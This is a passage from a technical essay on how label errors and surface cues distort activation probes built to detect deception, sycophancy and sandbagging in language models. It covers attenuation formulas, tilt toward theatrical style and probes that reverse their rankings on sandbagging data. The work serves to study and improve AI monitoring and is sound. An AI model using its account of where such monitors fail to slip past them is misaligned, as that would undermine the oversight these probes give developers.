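When positives are rare, false positives distort estimates much more than missed cases do. Hempenius, Groenwold and colleagues (2021), in *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology*, simulated studies that use health records to identify who took a drug. In one simulation, 10% of people took a drug that doubled their risk of illness from 10% to 20%. When the records missed a quarter of the users, the observed relative risk fell from 2.0 to 1.95. When a quarter of the recorded users had never taken the drug, it fell to 1.75. The attenuation factors are 0.97 and 0.75. Missed users are a small share of the large group recorded as nonusers, but false users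 make up a quarter of the small group recorded as users. Labels taken from the instruction to lie also contain false positives.

### The boundary of a linear discriminant

Linear discriminant analysis also uses the covariance within each class, which label errors distort too. They turn each labelled class into a mixture, which has more spread than a pure class, but the extra spread lies entirely along the line between the two true averages. With Σ as the true covariance within classes, the estimate from faulty labels approaches

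Σ + α(μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ

where α is a positive number that grows with the amount of mixing (0.091 in the running example). Multiplying μ₁ − μ₀ by the inverse of this matrix gives a vector parallel to the correct one. The probe's boundary therefore has the right orientation, but it may be in the wrong place.

Lachenbruch, who began the study of label errors in 1966, showed that linear discriminant analysis withstands random label flips if the two classes are equally common. In *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018), Cannings, Fan and Samworth prove that if one class is more common, the boundary ends up in the wrong place however much data there is, except at one particular distance between the classes. They assume normal distributions and the same flip rate in both classes.

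Their example has a common class, with 90% of the observations, centred at −1 on the axis that separates the classes, and a rare class centred at +1. Both have a standard deviation of 1. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, their formula moves the boundary from 1.10 to 2.02, well past the centre of the rare class. The overall error rate rises only from 7.0% to 8.6%, but the share of the rare class that the classifier catches falls from 46% to 15.5%. If the rare class were deception, the classifier would miss most of the lies that a correctly placed boundary would catch.

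AUROC is 0.92 with either boundary, because only the threshold has changed. Label errors can move the threshold in either direction. In this example, the halfway threshold of a difference of means moves from 0 to −0.75, towards the common class, which causes more false alarms instead of more misses. In both cases, a developer can repair the probe without retraining it by choosing a new threshold on a sample with trustworthy labels.

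### What happens to logistic regression

A transcript gets a positive label either because it is positive and the labeller recognises it, or because it is negative and the labeller makes a mistake. With constant error rates, adding the two probabilities gives

P(label = 1 | x) = (1 − specificity) + J × P(true = 1 | x)

In the running example, the probability of a positive label is 0.10 + 0.70 × P(true = 1 | x). The most blatant lie has an 80% chance of a positive label, and the most innocent transcript has a 10% chance. A logistic curve runs from 0 to 1, so it can't fit this pattern exactly, and the fitted curve is flatter than it would be with correct labels.

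The amount of flattening depends on where the transcripts lie. Logistic regression works in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The last column of this table shows how much the log-odds of a positive label change per unit change in the log-odds of deception.

| True probability of deception | Probability of a positive label | Share of the slope that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.107 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.45 |
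| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.730 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.793 | 0.04 |

The values come from the attenuation factor formula, with a single transcript's probability in place of the base rate. Label errors remove less than a third of the slope for borderline transcripts but nearly all of it for clear ones.

The effect of these label errors on the probe's direction depends on how the activations are distributed. The direction stays the same if the activations of the two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. In that case, one can choose coordinates so that a single axis contains all the information about deception and the others are independent of it. The best-fitting probe gives those other axes no weight, with or without label errors.

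With real activations, the errors may also change the probe's direction. Suppose one feature varies mainly among borderline transcripts and another mainly among blatant lies. The errors shrink the second feature's weight far more than the first's, so the probe's direction tilts towards the first feature.

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, give a more general account. They consider training that gives the two labelled classes equal weight, and show that

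loss on faulty labels = (PPV + NPV − 1) × loss on true labels + extra term

The same probe minimises the first part and the loss on perfect labels, and the first part's multiplier is again the attenuation factor. The extra term depends on the sum of the losses a transcript would incur under a positive and a negative label. For logistic regression, that sum is 1.39 at a score of 0 and 5.01 at a score of 5 or −5, so the extra term penalises scores more the further they are from 0. This shrinks w and can also change its direction. For some other losses the sum is constant, so label errors don't change the best probe.

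### The cost in data

These results all assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, the observed averages also contain random variation, which can change the direction of w more when w is shorter.

The variance of a difference between two averages is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the sizes of the two groups. With perfect labels, the running example gives 1/2,000 + 1/8,000 = 0.000625. With the faulty labels it gives 1/2,400 + 1/7,600 = 0.000548, a little less, because the groups are closer in size. The squared difference, however, is only 0.614² = 0.377 of what it was. Each transcript is therefore worth

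0.377 × 0.000625 / 0.000548 = 0.43

of a correctly labelled one, and a developer needs about 2.3 times as many for the same precision, or 23,300 instead of 10,000. The general formula for this multiple is

1 / (J × attenuation factor)

For the same labeller it is about 2.0 if half of the transcripts are deceptive and about 20 if only 1% are.

This calculation ignores the extra spread that mixing causes within the labelled groups. If the classes are two standard deviations apart, including this spread raises the multiple to about 4 for estimating the length of w. The spread matters less for estimating w's direction, because it lies along the line between the classes, while most of the error in direction comes from the thousands of other dimensions.

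Suppose, as a simple model, that the activations have 4,096 dimensions with equal variance in each, and that the class means are two standard deviations apart. The best possible AUROC is then 0.92. A difference-of-means probe trained on the 10,000 transcripts reaches about 0.865 with perfect labels and 0.815 with the faulty ones. Real activations vary far more in some dimensions than in others, so the numbers would differ, but random errors still make a probe worse when data are limited.

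Cannings and colleagues found a similar effect for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which assign each case to the most common class among its closest training examples. If noise flips a share ρ of the labels in each class, the main variance term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². For balanced classes, the formula for a difference of means gives the same factor.

### Experiments with flipped labels

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive test on language-model activations. They trained probes on the activations of the open model Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as recognising spam or telling whether a headline made the front page. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels at random, in steps of five percentage points, and left the test labels unchanged.

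Kantamneni and colleagues were mainly interested in sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They hoped that a probe limited to such features would have less opportunity to fit wrong labels. They compared ordinary logistic regression with a version that used 128 of these features, and found that the features did not help on average at any flip rate. They got the same result with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

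An earlier post by the two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, describes how probe performance changed as the flip rate rose on more than 60 datasets, each with 1,024 training examples. They scored each probe twice, against clean test labels and against test labels with the same share of flips as the training data. The probes agreed better with the clean labels, which is unsurprising because even a perfect probe loses points when the test labels are wrong. More informatively, the scores against clean labels held up over a range of flip rates and then fell sharply.

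Label noise reduces the effective number of examples, which could explain the sharp fall. With balanced classes and a flip rate of 10%, 1,024 labels are about as useful as 655 correct ones. At 30% they are equivalent to 164 correct labels, at 40% to 41, and at 45% to about 10. At 50% they contain no information. A probe for an easy task may need only a hundred or so correct labels, in which case its performance would hardly drop until the flip rate passed 30%.

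The post also concluded that sparse-autoencoder probes withstand label errors better. The larger study didn't confirm this, but *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives it some support. Goodfire trained probes to find personal information in messages to an AI agent, and changed between 1% and 50% of the training labels to a wrong category of information. It reports that sparse-autoencoder probes did better than probes on the raw activations. However, its main comparison used a different classifier for each kind of input (a random forest and boosted trees), so the classifiers may explain some of the difference.

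Kantamneni and colleagues also looked at label errors that had not been added deliberately. They used CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Some of these differences may be the models' mistakes. In the earlier post, the models' verdicts changed with the wording of the prompt, and the researchers chose a prompt that also required correct punctuation. Linguistics students who rated CoLA sentences for its creators disagreed with 13% of the labels.

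A logistic probe trained on the original CoLA labels matched the models' verdicts about as often as the labels did. If the label errors had been random flips and grammaticality had been easy to read from the activations, the probe should have been more accurate than its labels. Either the task is hard for a probe or the errors follow a pattern that the probe learned, but this comparison doesn't show which.

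### When there are only a few positives

Averages offer little protection against label errors when a developer has only a few examples of misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on one to ten positive examples to recognise spam from Gemma-2-9B's activations and dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark from Llama-3.3-70B's. They kept only examples where the model appeared to know the right answer.

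Adding all the remaining negatives to balanced training sets, for a total of 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for MASK, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was no more than 0.007. On text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the spam probes' AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered their recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031.

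The variance formula suggests why extra negatives help only up to a point. With five examples of each class, 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ is 0.4. Raising the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to 0.2006, and adding more can't bring it below 0.2, because the five positives alone contribute 0.2.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of a wrong label, which Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't study. If one of the five positives is really a negative, PPV is 0.8. Nearly all of the negative labels are right, so the attenuation factor is also about 0.8, and the five positives are equivalent to 5 × 0.8² = 3.2 correct ones. Removing the wrong one would leave four, so a false positive is worse than a missing example. If one of three positives is wrong, the three are equivalent to 1.3 correct ones, and removing the wrong one would leave two.

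A false negative does far less harm than a false positive. One lie among 1,750 negatives shifts their average by less than 0.1% of the distance between the classes, and the main harm is that the developer has one fewer positive to train on. The same imbalance affects logistic probes if training gives both classes equal total weight, as Tyagi and Heimersheim's did, because each of five positives then carries 10% of the weight in the loss. A developer with so few positives should read all of them before checking any negatives.

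Test results are just as fragile when there are few positives. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) examines whether a score follows the surface of a text more closely than its meaning. In one set of 520 examples, only three were positive by meaning, and changing four labels, chosen for their effect, erased the gap between surface and meaning. In a set of 1,319 examples with more positives, erasing the gap took 162 changes.

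In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiments, adding positives written by a language model helped only in moderation. Doubling the positives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 and their recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.104. Across all 13 types of probe, tripling the positives worked best.

Random label errors would not explain why adding many more model-written examples made the probes worse. Suppose that a developer has five real positives and that half of the model-written ones fail to show the behaviour. Doubling the set with written examples gives ten positives with a PPV of 0.75, equivalent to 10 × 0.75² = 5.6 correct ones. Increasing it tenfold gives 50 with a PPV of 0.55, equivalent to 15.1. If the written examples help when they double the set, they should help more in larger numbers, as long as their errors are random and the examples are independent of one another.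 They probably weren't independent. Tyagi and Heimersheim read the generated spam and found that some of it was very similar, and near-copies add weight to a shared style without adding much information about spam.

### Exceptions to the rule of shrinkage

A common rule in epidemiology is that nondifferential error biases a result towards the null (no effect). Researchers who find an effect despite poor measurements sometimes cite this rule to argue that the true effect must be larger. Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026) state the rule more carefully in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*. They say that such error biases results towards the null "on average", and they list several exceptions.

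These label errors shrink the measured difference on average, but chance can still make the estimate from a single small dataset too large. If the running example had only 100 transcripts, and deceptive and honest transcripts differed by half a standard deviation on some feature, the faulty labels would give an average estimate of 0.31 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.24. Roughly one dataset in five would then overstate the true difference of 0.5. With 10,000 transcripts this would almost never happen. The risk is greater when researchers search many layers or features and report the largest difference, because they are more likely to pick out estimates that chance has inflated.

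The rule can also fail when there are more than two categories. Hempenius and colleagues simulated two drugs that both double a patient's risk. If 20% of the recorded users of one drug and 40% of those of the other never take it, the observed risks are 18% and 16%. These errors make the second drug seem safer, with a relative risk of 0.89 instead of the true 1.0.

A probe that distinguishes sycophancy from deception could go wrong in the same way. Suppose both behaviours raise some feature of the activations by the same amount compared with honest answers. If 20% of the answers labelled deceptive and 40% of those labelled sycophantic are actually honest, the feature will be higher on average among the answers labelled deceptive. The probe will use it to tell the two behaviours apart, although the difference comes only from the labels' error rates. Similarly, with graded labels, if some severe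 cases are labelled mild, mild cases will look more different from honest ones than they are.

Another exception arises when a study measures two things with error and the errors depend on each other. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire in which people report both their exposure and their illness. A computer records activations exactly, so they don't introduce such errors, but the errors could arise when a researcher uses noisy labels for two kinds of misbehaviour to study whether they occur together.

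Suppose that deception and sycophancy each occur in 20% of 10,000 transcripts and are unrelated. A judge labels both, but on a random fifth of the transcripts it fails and answers "no" to both questions. It labels 1,600 transcripts deceptive, and 20% of these also get the sycophancy label, compared with 15% of the other 8,400. Each label is nondifferential on its own, but the two behaviours seem related because the judge's failures remove both labels at once.

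Cooper and colleagues also list Berkson error, in which everybody in a group receives the group's average value and the true values vary around it. A probe's training data would have this error if each transcript were labelled with the lying rate of its prompt condition, say 0.8, instead of a 1 or a 0. In a linear regression, Berkson error makes estimates less precise but doesn't shrink them. It can bias models that work on a logarithmic scale.

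Sometimes poor measurement reverses a result. Cooper and colleagues describe a study of silica dust and lupus in which standard job codes gave a relative risk of 0.4 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.9), which would suggest that silica protected workers. Detailed histories of the tasks people had done gave 2.9 (1.3 to 6.4). Shrinkage can move a relative risk of 2.9 towards 1 but not below 1, and the confidence intervals make chance an unlikely explanation. The errors in the job codes were probably not of the random, two-category kind for which the rule holds.

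## Label errors that follow the content or style of the transcript

A judge model that mistakes a dramatic tone for dishonesty will make most of its errors on dramatic transcripts. The activations on those transcripts also encode the tone, so the errors are differential. Unlike random flips, these errors change a probe's direction however large the training set is. They can also create a false association, or exaggerate, hide or reverse a real one.

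### Why differential error is the normal case

For most probes, the labeller reads the transcript, and features unrelated to the misbehaviour affect its errors. The activations usually encode the same features, and training moves the probe towards anything that predicts the label, whether the label is right or wrong. The probe can therefore learn to rely on whatever misleads the labeller.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how style affects labellers. They took 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a list, a news report and a story. Human annotators who hadn't seen the original labels agreed with at least 99% of them, so the rewriting rarely changed whether a response was harmful. But when the responses were rewritten as stories, three of the four safety judges tested missed more of the harmful ones, by 10 to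 24 percentage points, and the fourth wrongly flagged more of the safe ones.

Those judges date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones also respond to style. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges preferred text with markdown formatting to plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests of bias and counted how many verdicts changed beyond chance. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100, slightly more than the older GPT-4o, which changed 8.7. Some errors are far more concentrated in particular formats. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges in Chinese. One flagged nearly all safe responses to several role-based prompt templates, and all seven missed most of the unsafe responses written as acrostics.

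Even highly accurate labels can bias results if their errors follow the content of the text. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared human annotations of 448,000 news comments with labels from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to flag a comment wrongly if the writer disclosed their race or ethnicity. Although the correlation was only 0.12, a regression on Perspective's labels showed a small negative effect of likes on toxicity that did not appear when the same regression used the human labels.

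Some reactions to wording are too erratic to matter much. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), language models often made different compensation decisions when the same complaint was reworded, but little of this variation followed the writing styles of particular social groups. Over thousands of transcripts, erratic reactions act like random label flips and largely cancel out. A probe's direction changes only to the extent that the errors share some feature, as they often seem to. In Hopkins and colleagues' study, GPT-5 changed far more of the labels in some settings than in others. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) estimates a separate error pattern for each cluster of similar items. With a recent annotator model, this method outperformed the main competing method in eight of ten comparisons, though only four of the differences were larger than the competing method's variation between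 runs.

Activations almost certainly encode style, since a model predicts the next word better if they record whether the text is a fairy tale or a police report. They also encode much else that is irrelevant to the label. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*) trained probes to tell arguments about facts from arguments about opinions. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 both within the sycophantic examples and within the non-sycophantic ones.

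The effect on training follows from the formula for a difference of means. With random errors, the honest transcripts among the positive labels are a random sample of all honest ones. Suppose instead that their average activations differ from the honest average by a vector e, while the missed lies are still a random sample. Then

μ₊ − μ₋ = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (μ₁ − μ₀) + F × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋) × e

where F is the number of false positives, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. The first term is the shrunken true direction. The second pulls the probe towards whatever the false positives have in common. Doubling the dataset doubles F, n₊ and n₋, so this term stays the same. More and colleagues define systematic error in the same way, as error that would remain even in an infinitely large study.

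Interviewer bias is a similar problem in epidemiology. The PPR Panel, which advises the European Food Safety Authority on pesticides, describes interviewers who ask about illness differently, intentionally or not, because they know that a person was exposed. Researchers can often keep the exposure secret from interviewers, but they can't hide a transcript's style from a judge that has to read it.

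### Labels set by an outside fact

The best objection is that some labels don't come from reading the transcript. If a script labels a transcript deceptive because the system prompt told the model to lie, the label is set before the model writes anything, so theatrical language in the transcript can't affect it.

An instruction label can ignore style and still have differential errors, because an error is differential if it depends on anything the activations encode, including the instruction. In Jayabahu's game, every mislabelled honest answer is given to the rival, so the error rate among honest answers is 100% after the instruction to lie and 0% after the instruction to be truthful, the largest difference possible. Jayabahu's probes showed that the activations encode the difference between the two instructions.

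A program that compares the model's answer with a stored fact is unaffected by tone, but it may mislabel answers in an unexpected format, and the activations also encode format. The objection holds for errors unrelated to anything the activations encode, such as a mix-up of files or the deliberate random flips in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments. It also holds trivially if the model always obeys the instruction, because the labels then contain no errors. Even then, the instruction predicts the label, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of deception.

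### An example with theatrical transcripts

In the running example, suppose that half of the lies and half of the honest answers have a theatrical style. The labeller recognises 80% of the lies in either style. It wrongly flags 18% of the honest theatrical transcripts but only 2% of the honest plain ones.

| | Labelled deceptive | Labelled honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, theatrical | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
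| Deceptive, plain | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest, theatrical | 720 | 3,280 | 4,000 |
| Honest, plain | 80 | 3,920 | 4,000 |
| Total | 2,400 | 7,600 | 10,000 |

The labeller's overall sensitivity and specificity are still 0.80 and 0.90, so an audit that reported only those two numbers would not reveal any change. But theatrical style now appears in 1,520 of the 2,400 transcripts labelled positive (63.3%) and 3,480 of the 7,600 labelled negative (45.8%), a gap of 17.5 percentage points.

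Suppose that style and deception correspond to perpendicular directions in activation space, and that the two styles are as far apart as lies and honest answers. The difference of means then has a component of 0.614 along the deception direction, which is the attenuation factor, and one of 0.175 along the style direction. The angle between the probe and the true direction is

arctan(0.175 / 0.614) ≈ 16°

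With ten times as many transcripts, the proportions and the angle would be the same.

More generally, if a share t of transcripts is theatrical and the false-positive rates are f₁ for theatrical and f₀ for plain ones, the tangent of the angle is

t(1 − t)(f₁ − f₀) / (J × π)

The base rate π is in the denominator, so the tilt grows as deception gets rarer. With these error rates, the tilt is 6.5° if half of the transcripts are deceptive and 80° if 1% are, in which case the probe mainly detects theatrical style.

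If lies and honest answers are two standard deviations apart, and so are theatrical and plain transcripts, a tilt of 16° lowers AUROC, the usual summary measure, only from 0.92 to about 0.905. The damage is clearer at a false-positive rate of 1%, where overall recall falls from 37% to 32%. The probe then catches 42% of theatrical lies but only 22% of plain ones, and it flags 1.6% of honest theatrical transcripts and 0.4% of honest plain ones.

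Linear discriminant analysis helps only a little, reducing the tilt to about 13° under the same assumptions. Nor would a more flexible probe solve the problem. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the error rates vary with x, which gives

P(label = 1 | x) = sensitivity(x) × P(true = 1 | x) + [1 − specificity(x)] × [1 − P(true = 1 | x)]

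By this formula, a theatrical transcript that is certainly honest has an 18% chance of a positive label, the same as a plain transcript with a 20.5% chance of being deceptive. A probe that fitted the labels perfectly would give both transcripts the same score.

Menon and colleagues prove that label errors don't change which classifier has the best overall accuracy, provided the error rate is always below one half and is the same for positives and negatives with the same activations. The rate can still vary between transcripts. If errors are most common among borderline cases, the ranking is also preserved under some further conditions. A judge that errs on hard cases is therefore less of a problem than one that errs on a particular style. But these results assume a classifier that can take any shape, and Menon and colleagues warn that the accuracy result may fail for restricted classes, which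 include linear probes.

Error rates from real judges give angles similar to the 16° from the invented rates. The next table uses the error rates of the judges that Eiras and colleagues tested. The calculation assumes that 20% of transcripts are harmful, that half of each class is in story form, and again that the two directions are perpendicular and the differences equal in size.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original and story | Safe responses flagged, original and story | Resulting tilt |
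|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12%, 36% | 22%, 14% | 17° away from stories |
| ShieldGemma | 50%, 70% | 10%, 4% | 23° away from stories |
| WildGuard | 2%, 12% | 12%, 6% | 7° away from stories |
| LLaMA Guard | 4%, 2% | 12%, 18% | 6° towards stories |

These angles are rough estimates, because each error rate comes from only 50 responses and LLaMA Guard's result depends on four changed verdicts. Still, the judges don't all err in the same direction, so the same transcripts could produce probes with opposite biases, depending on which judge labelled them.

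### Exaggerated and reversed associations

So far, theatrical style has been unrelated to deception. If the two are related, the same labeller's errors can make the relationship look stronger than it is, or make it look reversed. In each row below, half of the honest transcripts are theatrical, and the labeller's error rates are the same as before.

| Theatrical share of lies | True difference from honest transcripts | Theatrical share of positive labels | Theatrical share of negative labels | Difference between the labels |
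|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 63.3% | 45.8% | +17.5 points |
| 60% | +10 points | 70.0% | 46.3% | +23.7 points |
| 40% | −10 points | 56.7% | 45.3% | +11.4 points |

In the second row, the labels make a real difference look more than twice as large as it is. Random errors with the same overall rates would have shrunk it to 6.1 points. In the third row, lies are less theatrical than honest answers, but a difference of means would treat theatrical style as a sign of deception.

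In all three results, the difference between the labels is 0.614 times the true difference, plus 17.5 points. A true difference of −28.6 points would therefore disappear from the labels. A researcher who finds an association in judge-labelled data can't assume that the true association is larger, or even that it has the same sign.

Within each style, though, the errors in this example are random. Epidemiologists would call them nondifferential given style, since *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* defines nondifferential error as error whose rates stay constant once certain characteristics are held fixed. Comparing theatrical lies with theatrical honest answers, and plain lies with plain honest answers, would give the right direction. This works only if someone has identified the feature the errors follow.

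### Surface cues and changes of distribution

A probe can learn to respond to theatrical style even when every label in its training dataset is correct. Researchers who use role-play to elicit lies, for example, might produce such a dataset in which 64.3% of the lies and 35.7% of the honest answers are theatrical. A difference-of-means probe trained on it also tilts by 16°, so examining the probe can't show whether wrong labels caused the tilt.

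Von Klinski and colleagues provide a real example of such a design cue. They asked three models factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The first author checked that each answer had the right label, so label error is an unlikely explanation for the results. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so the prompt alone predicted the label perfectly.

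Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both answers after the persona prompt. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC of a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of a probe trained on pairs of answers that shared a prompt barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. After the persona prompt, the true answer was less likely and went against the role, which could also explain the first probe's drop.

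Removing one cue can leave others. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. The probe that had stayed at 0.901 now scored 0.032, so it ranked the false answer above the true one in nearly every pair. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5, and the exception ranked answers the wrong way round in some of the other tests.

The third possible cause of a failure is a change of distribution. The labels are right and style is balanced in training, but the probe is tested on a new kind of transcript, such as multiple-choice answers when it was trained on free dialogue. This often happens together with a design cue, because a cue that predicts the true status in training does visible harm only when the test data lack or reverse it.

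Checks on the labels and the transcripts can separate the three causes:

| Check | Label error | Design cue | Change of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel training transcripts by a reference standard | Wrong labels cluster in one style | Labels are right, but lies and honest answers differ in style | Labels are right and style is balanced |
| Rewrite transcripts in another style without changing their true status | The labeller's verdicts change | The verdicts stay the same, but the probe's scores change | Neither changes much |
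| Test on new transcripts like the training ones, with reference labels and balanced styles | The probe favours one style | The probe favours one style | The probe does well here but fails on the new kind |

The first check is the most important for label error. It must compare error rates between styles among transcripts with the same true status, rather than only measure an overall error rate. In the theatrical example, a researcher who relabelled 200 honest transcripts of each style would expect to find about 36 errors in one group and 4 in the other.

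To run these checks, a researcher needs to know which styles to compare. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose surface patterns from unlabelled examples, each with a rule that a program can apply to any text, and then tests the patterns with edited texts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) instead used test items with misleading surface cues. On 220 such requests, probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the capability in question 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two classifiers that saw only the text. A test like this needs labels from a source that the same cues don't mislead. If the same labeller labels both the training and test data, a probe that has learned the labeller's mistakes is scored as correct when it repeats them.

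### Text-only baselines, instruction pairs and reversed rankings

Three recent results show that probes readily pick up the kinds of cues that label errors could follow. None of the experiments compared error rates between styles, so they can't show that differential label error occurred.

To study sycophancy, Baez and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write 3,000 conversation openings about facts and 3,000 about opinions. In each, the assistant disagrees with a user, who then objects with a stock phrase such as "That's not correct." Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled it. Each final dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples, balanced for average length. As a control, Baez and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the words of the replies, weighted by how distinctive they were, without any activations.

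| Model and topic | AUROC of the probe | AUROC from the words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, facts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama, facts | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Using only the words works nearly as well as using the activations, especially for Gemma. This shows that the labels correlate with a surface cue, but not that they are wrong. Sycophantic replies tend to contain phrases such as "You're right", and telling a user who is wrong that they are right is part of the behaviour, so a labeller can rely on those phrases and still be correct.

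A human annotator agreed with GPT-5 on 88 of 100 examples, so some labels in this dataset may be wrong. Baez and colleagues don't say whether the 12 disagreements had anything in common, but one of their published examples suggests a possible pattern. In it, a model correctly describes original sin, the user objects, and the model replies, "Okay, I understand you disagree." GPT-5 labelled this non-sycophantic because the model didn't say that the user was right. Another labeller might think the model gave in because it didn't defend its correct statement. If many of the disagreements were over replies like this one, the label errors would depend on wording, and the probe could learn them.

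A text-only baseline also can't rule out label error when the probe beats it by a wide margin, because the labeller may have reacted to something subtle that the activations encode but word counts miss. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to detect lies by four language models, starting with the reply text, then adding word probabilities and then hidden layers. Most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer they added, the one nearest the output. But adding inputs did not always help on types of lie that were absent from training, so some of the extra information was probably specific to the training data.

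The second result is that the choice of instructions mattered most. The 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* differed in their pair of honest and dishonest instructions, set of factual statements, tokens and layer. On Gemma-2-9B, the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on other deception datasets, and no other factor explained more than 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varies. The researchers wrote 57 very different pairs of instructions, ranging from white lies to forgery, whereas their 12 sets of statements all consisted of simple facts.

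This is evidence of a design cue, not of label error, because the label correctly records which instruction the model received. The researchers take the result to show that such probes detect an intent to deceive. But the training data don't distinguish intending to deceive from having read an instruction to deceive, so the probe can't learn to separate them. To call the labels wrong, we would have to say whether each transcript was really deceptive, which is hard when the model didn't choose the statement.

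A probe trained with the standard instruction pair flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when a model in the role of a Boeing spokesman answered a question about the 737 MAX. On a set of MASK examples where the model knew the facts, this probe's AUROC was 0.374. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the same examples with the same test labels. The choice of instructions therefore explains the low score much better than errors in the test labels do.

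In the third result, probes trained on role-play data usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones when tested on sandbagging data. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, released both datasets. Characters in the role-play data lie or tell the truth in free dialogue, while the sandbagging data has a model answering multiple-choice questions well or deliberately badly. The probes' AUROCs on the sandbagging data were between 0.157 and 0.273 across five open models with one to nine billion parameters.

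For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 0.157, but Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, got 0.606 for the same model and pair of datasets, using a different layer and different activation scaling. The score also depends on which tokens the probe averages over. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, a probe that averaged activations over the whole response scored 0.221, and one that averaged over the last four tokens scored 0.577. The sandbagging labels were the same for both probes, so errors in those labels alone can't explain why only one probe reversed the ranking.

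The activations contained the information needed to rank the sandbagging examples correctly. Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most, and a probe trained on sandbagging within those directions reached 0.869. When they used sandbagging labels only to pick about 14 of the 100 directions and fitted the weights on role-play, the probe reached 0.832. A language model described what each direction seemed to encode, and the directions the original probe relied on most appeared to reflect surface features of the role-play data. Yoo and Skapars didn't check these descriptions by altering the activations. The evidence suggests that the original probe ranked the sandbagging examples poorly because of surface cues combined with the change of distribution from role-play to sandbagging.

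Label errors could have contributed, but only if the styles were far enough apart in activation space. The probe from the theatrical example still has an AUROC of 0.83 on data in which every honest answer is theatrical and every lie is plain, so its 16° tilt alone isn't enough to reverse the ranking. The ranking would reverse if the distance between the styles were about 1.9 times the distance between lies and honest answers. The distance between free dialogue and multiple-choice answers may well be that large.

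## Checking a sample of the labels by a better method

The size of every distortion described so far depends on the labeller's error rates, which nobody can work out from the labels alone. In the running example, 24% of transcripts have a positive label. That figure could come from a perfect labeller and 2,400 lies, or from a labeller that misses 40% of 2,800 lies and wrongly flags 10% of the honest transcripts. Telling such cases apart requires labelling some of the transcripts again by a reference standard. Epidemiologists call this a validation substudy.

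### From reference standard to error rates

The reference standard has to be more accurate than the labeller on the kinds of cases the labeller gets wrong. If a judge model mistakes a dramatic tone for dishonesty, a second judge with the same weakness will make the same mistakes. A person who reads the transcript alongside the relevant facts and tool outputs is a safer choice. The usual formulas for error rates assume that the reference is never wrong, as *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* (Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi, 2013) states. Few references are that good, which is why medical researchers now tend to avoid the term "gold standard".

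The researcher should then draw a random sample of transcripts, with a known probability of selection for each. The first 400 files in a folder may all come from one prompt template, and a sample of transcripts picked because they looked odd will overstate the error rate.

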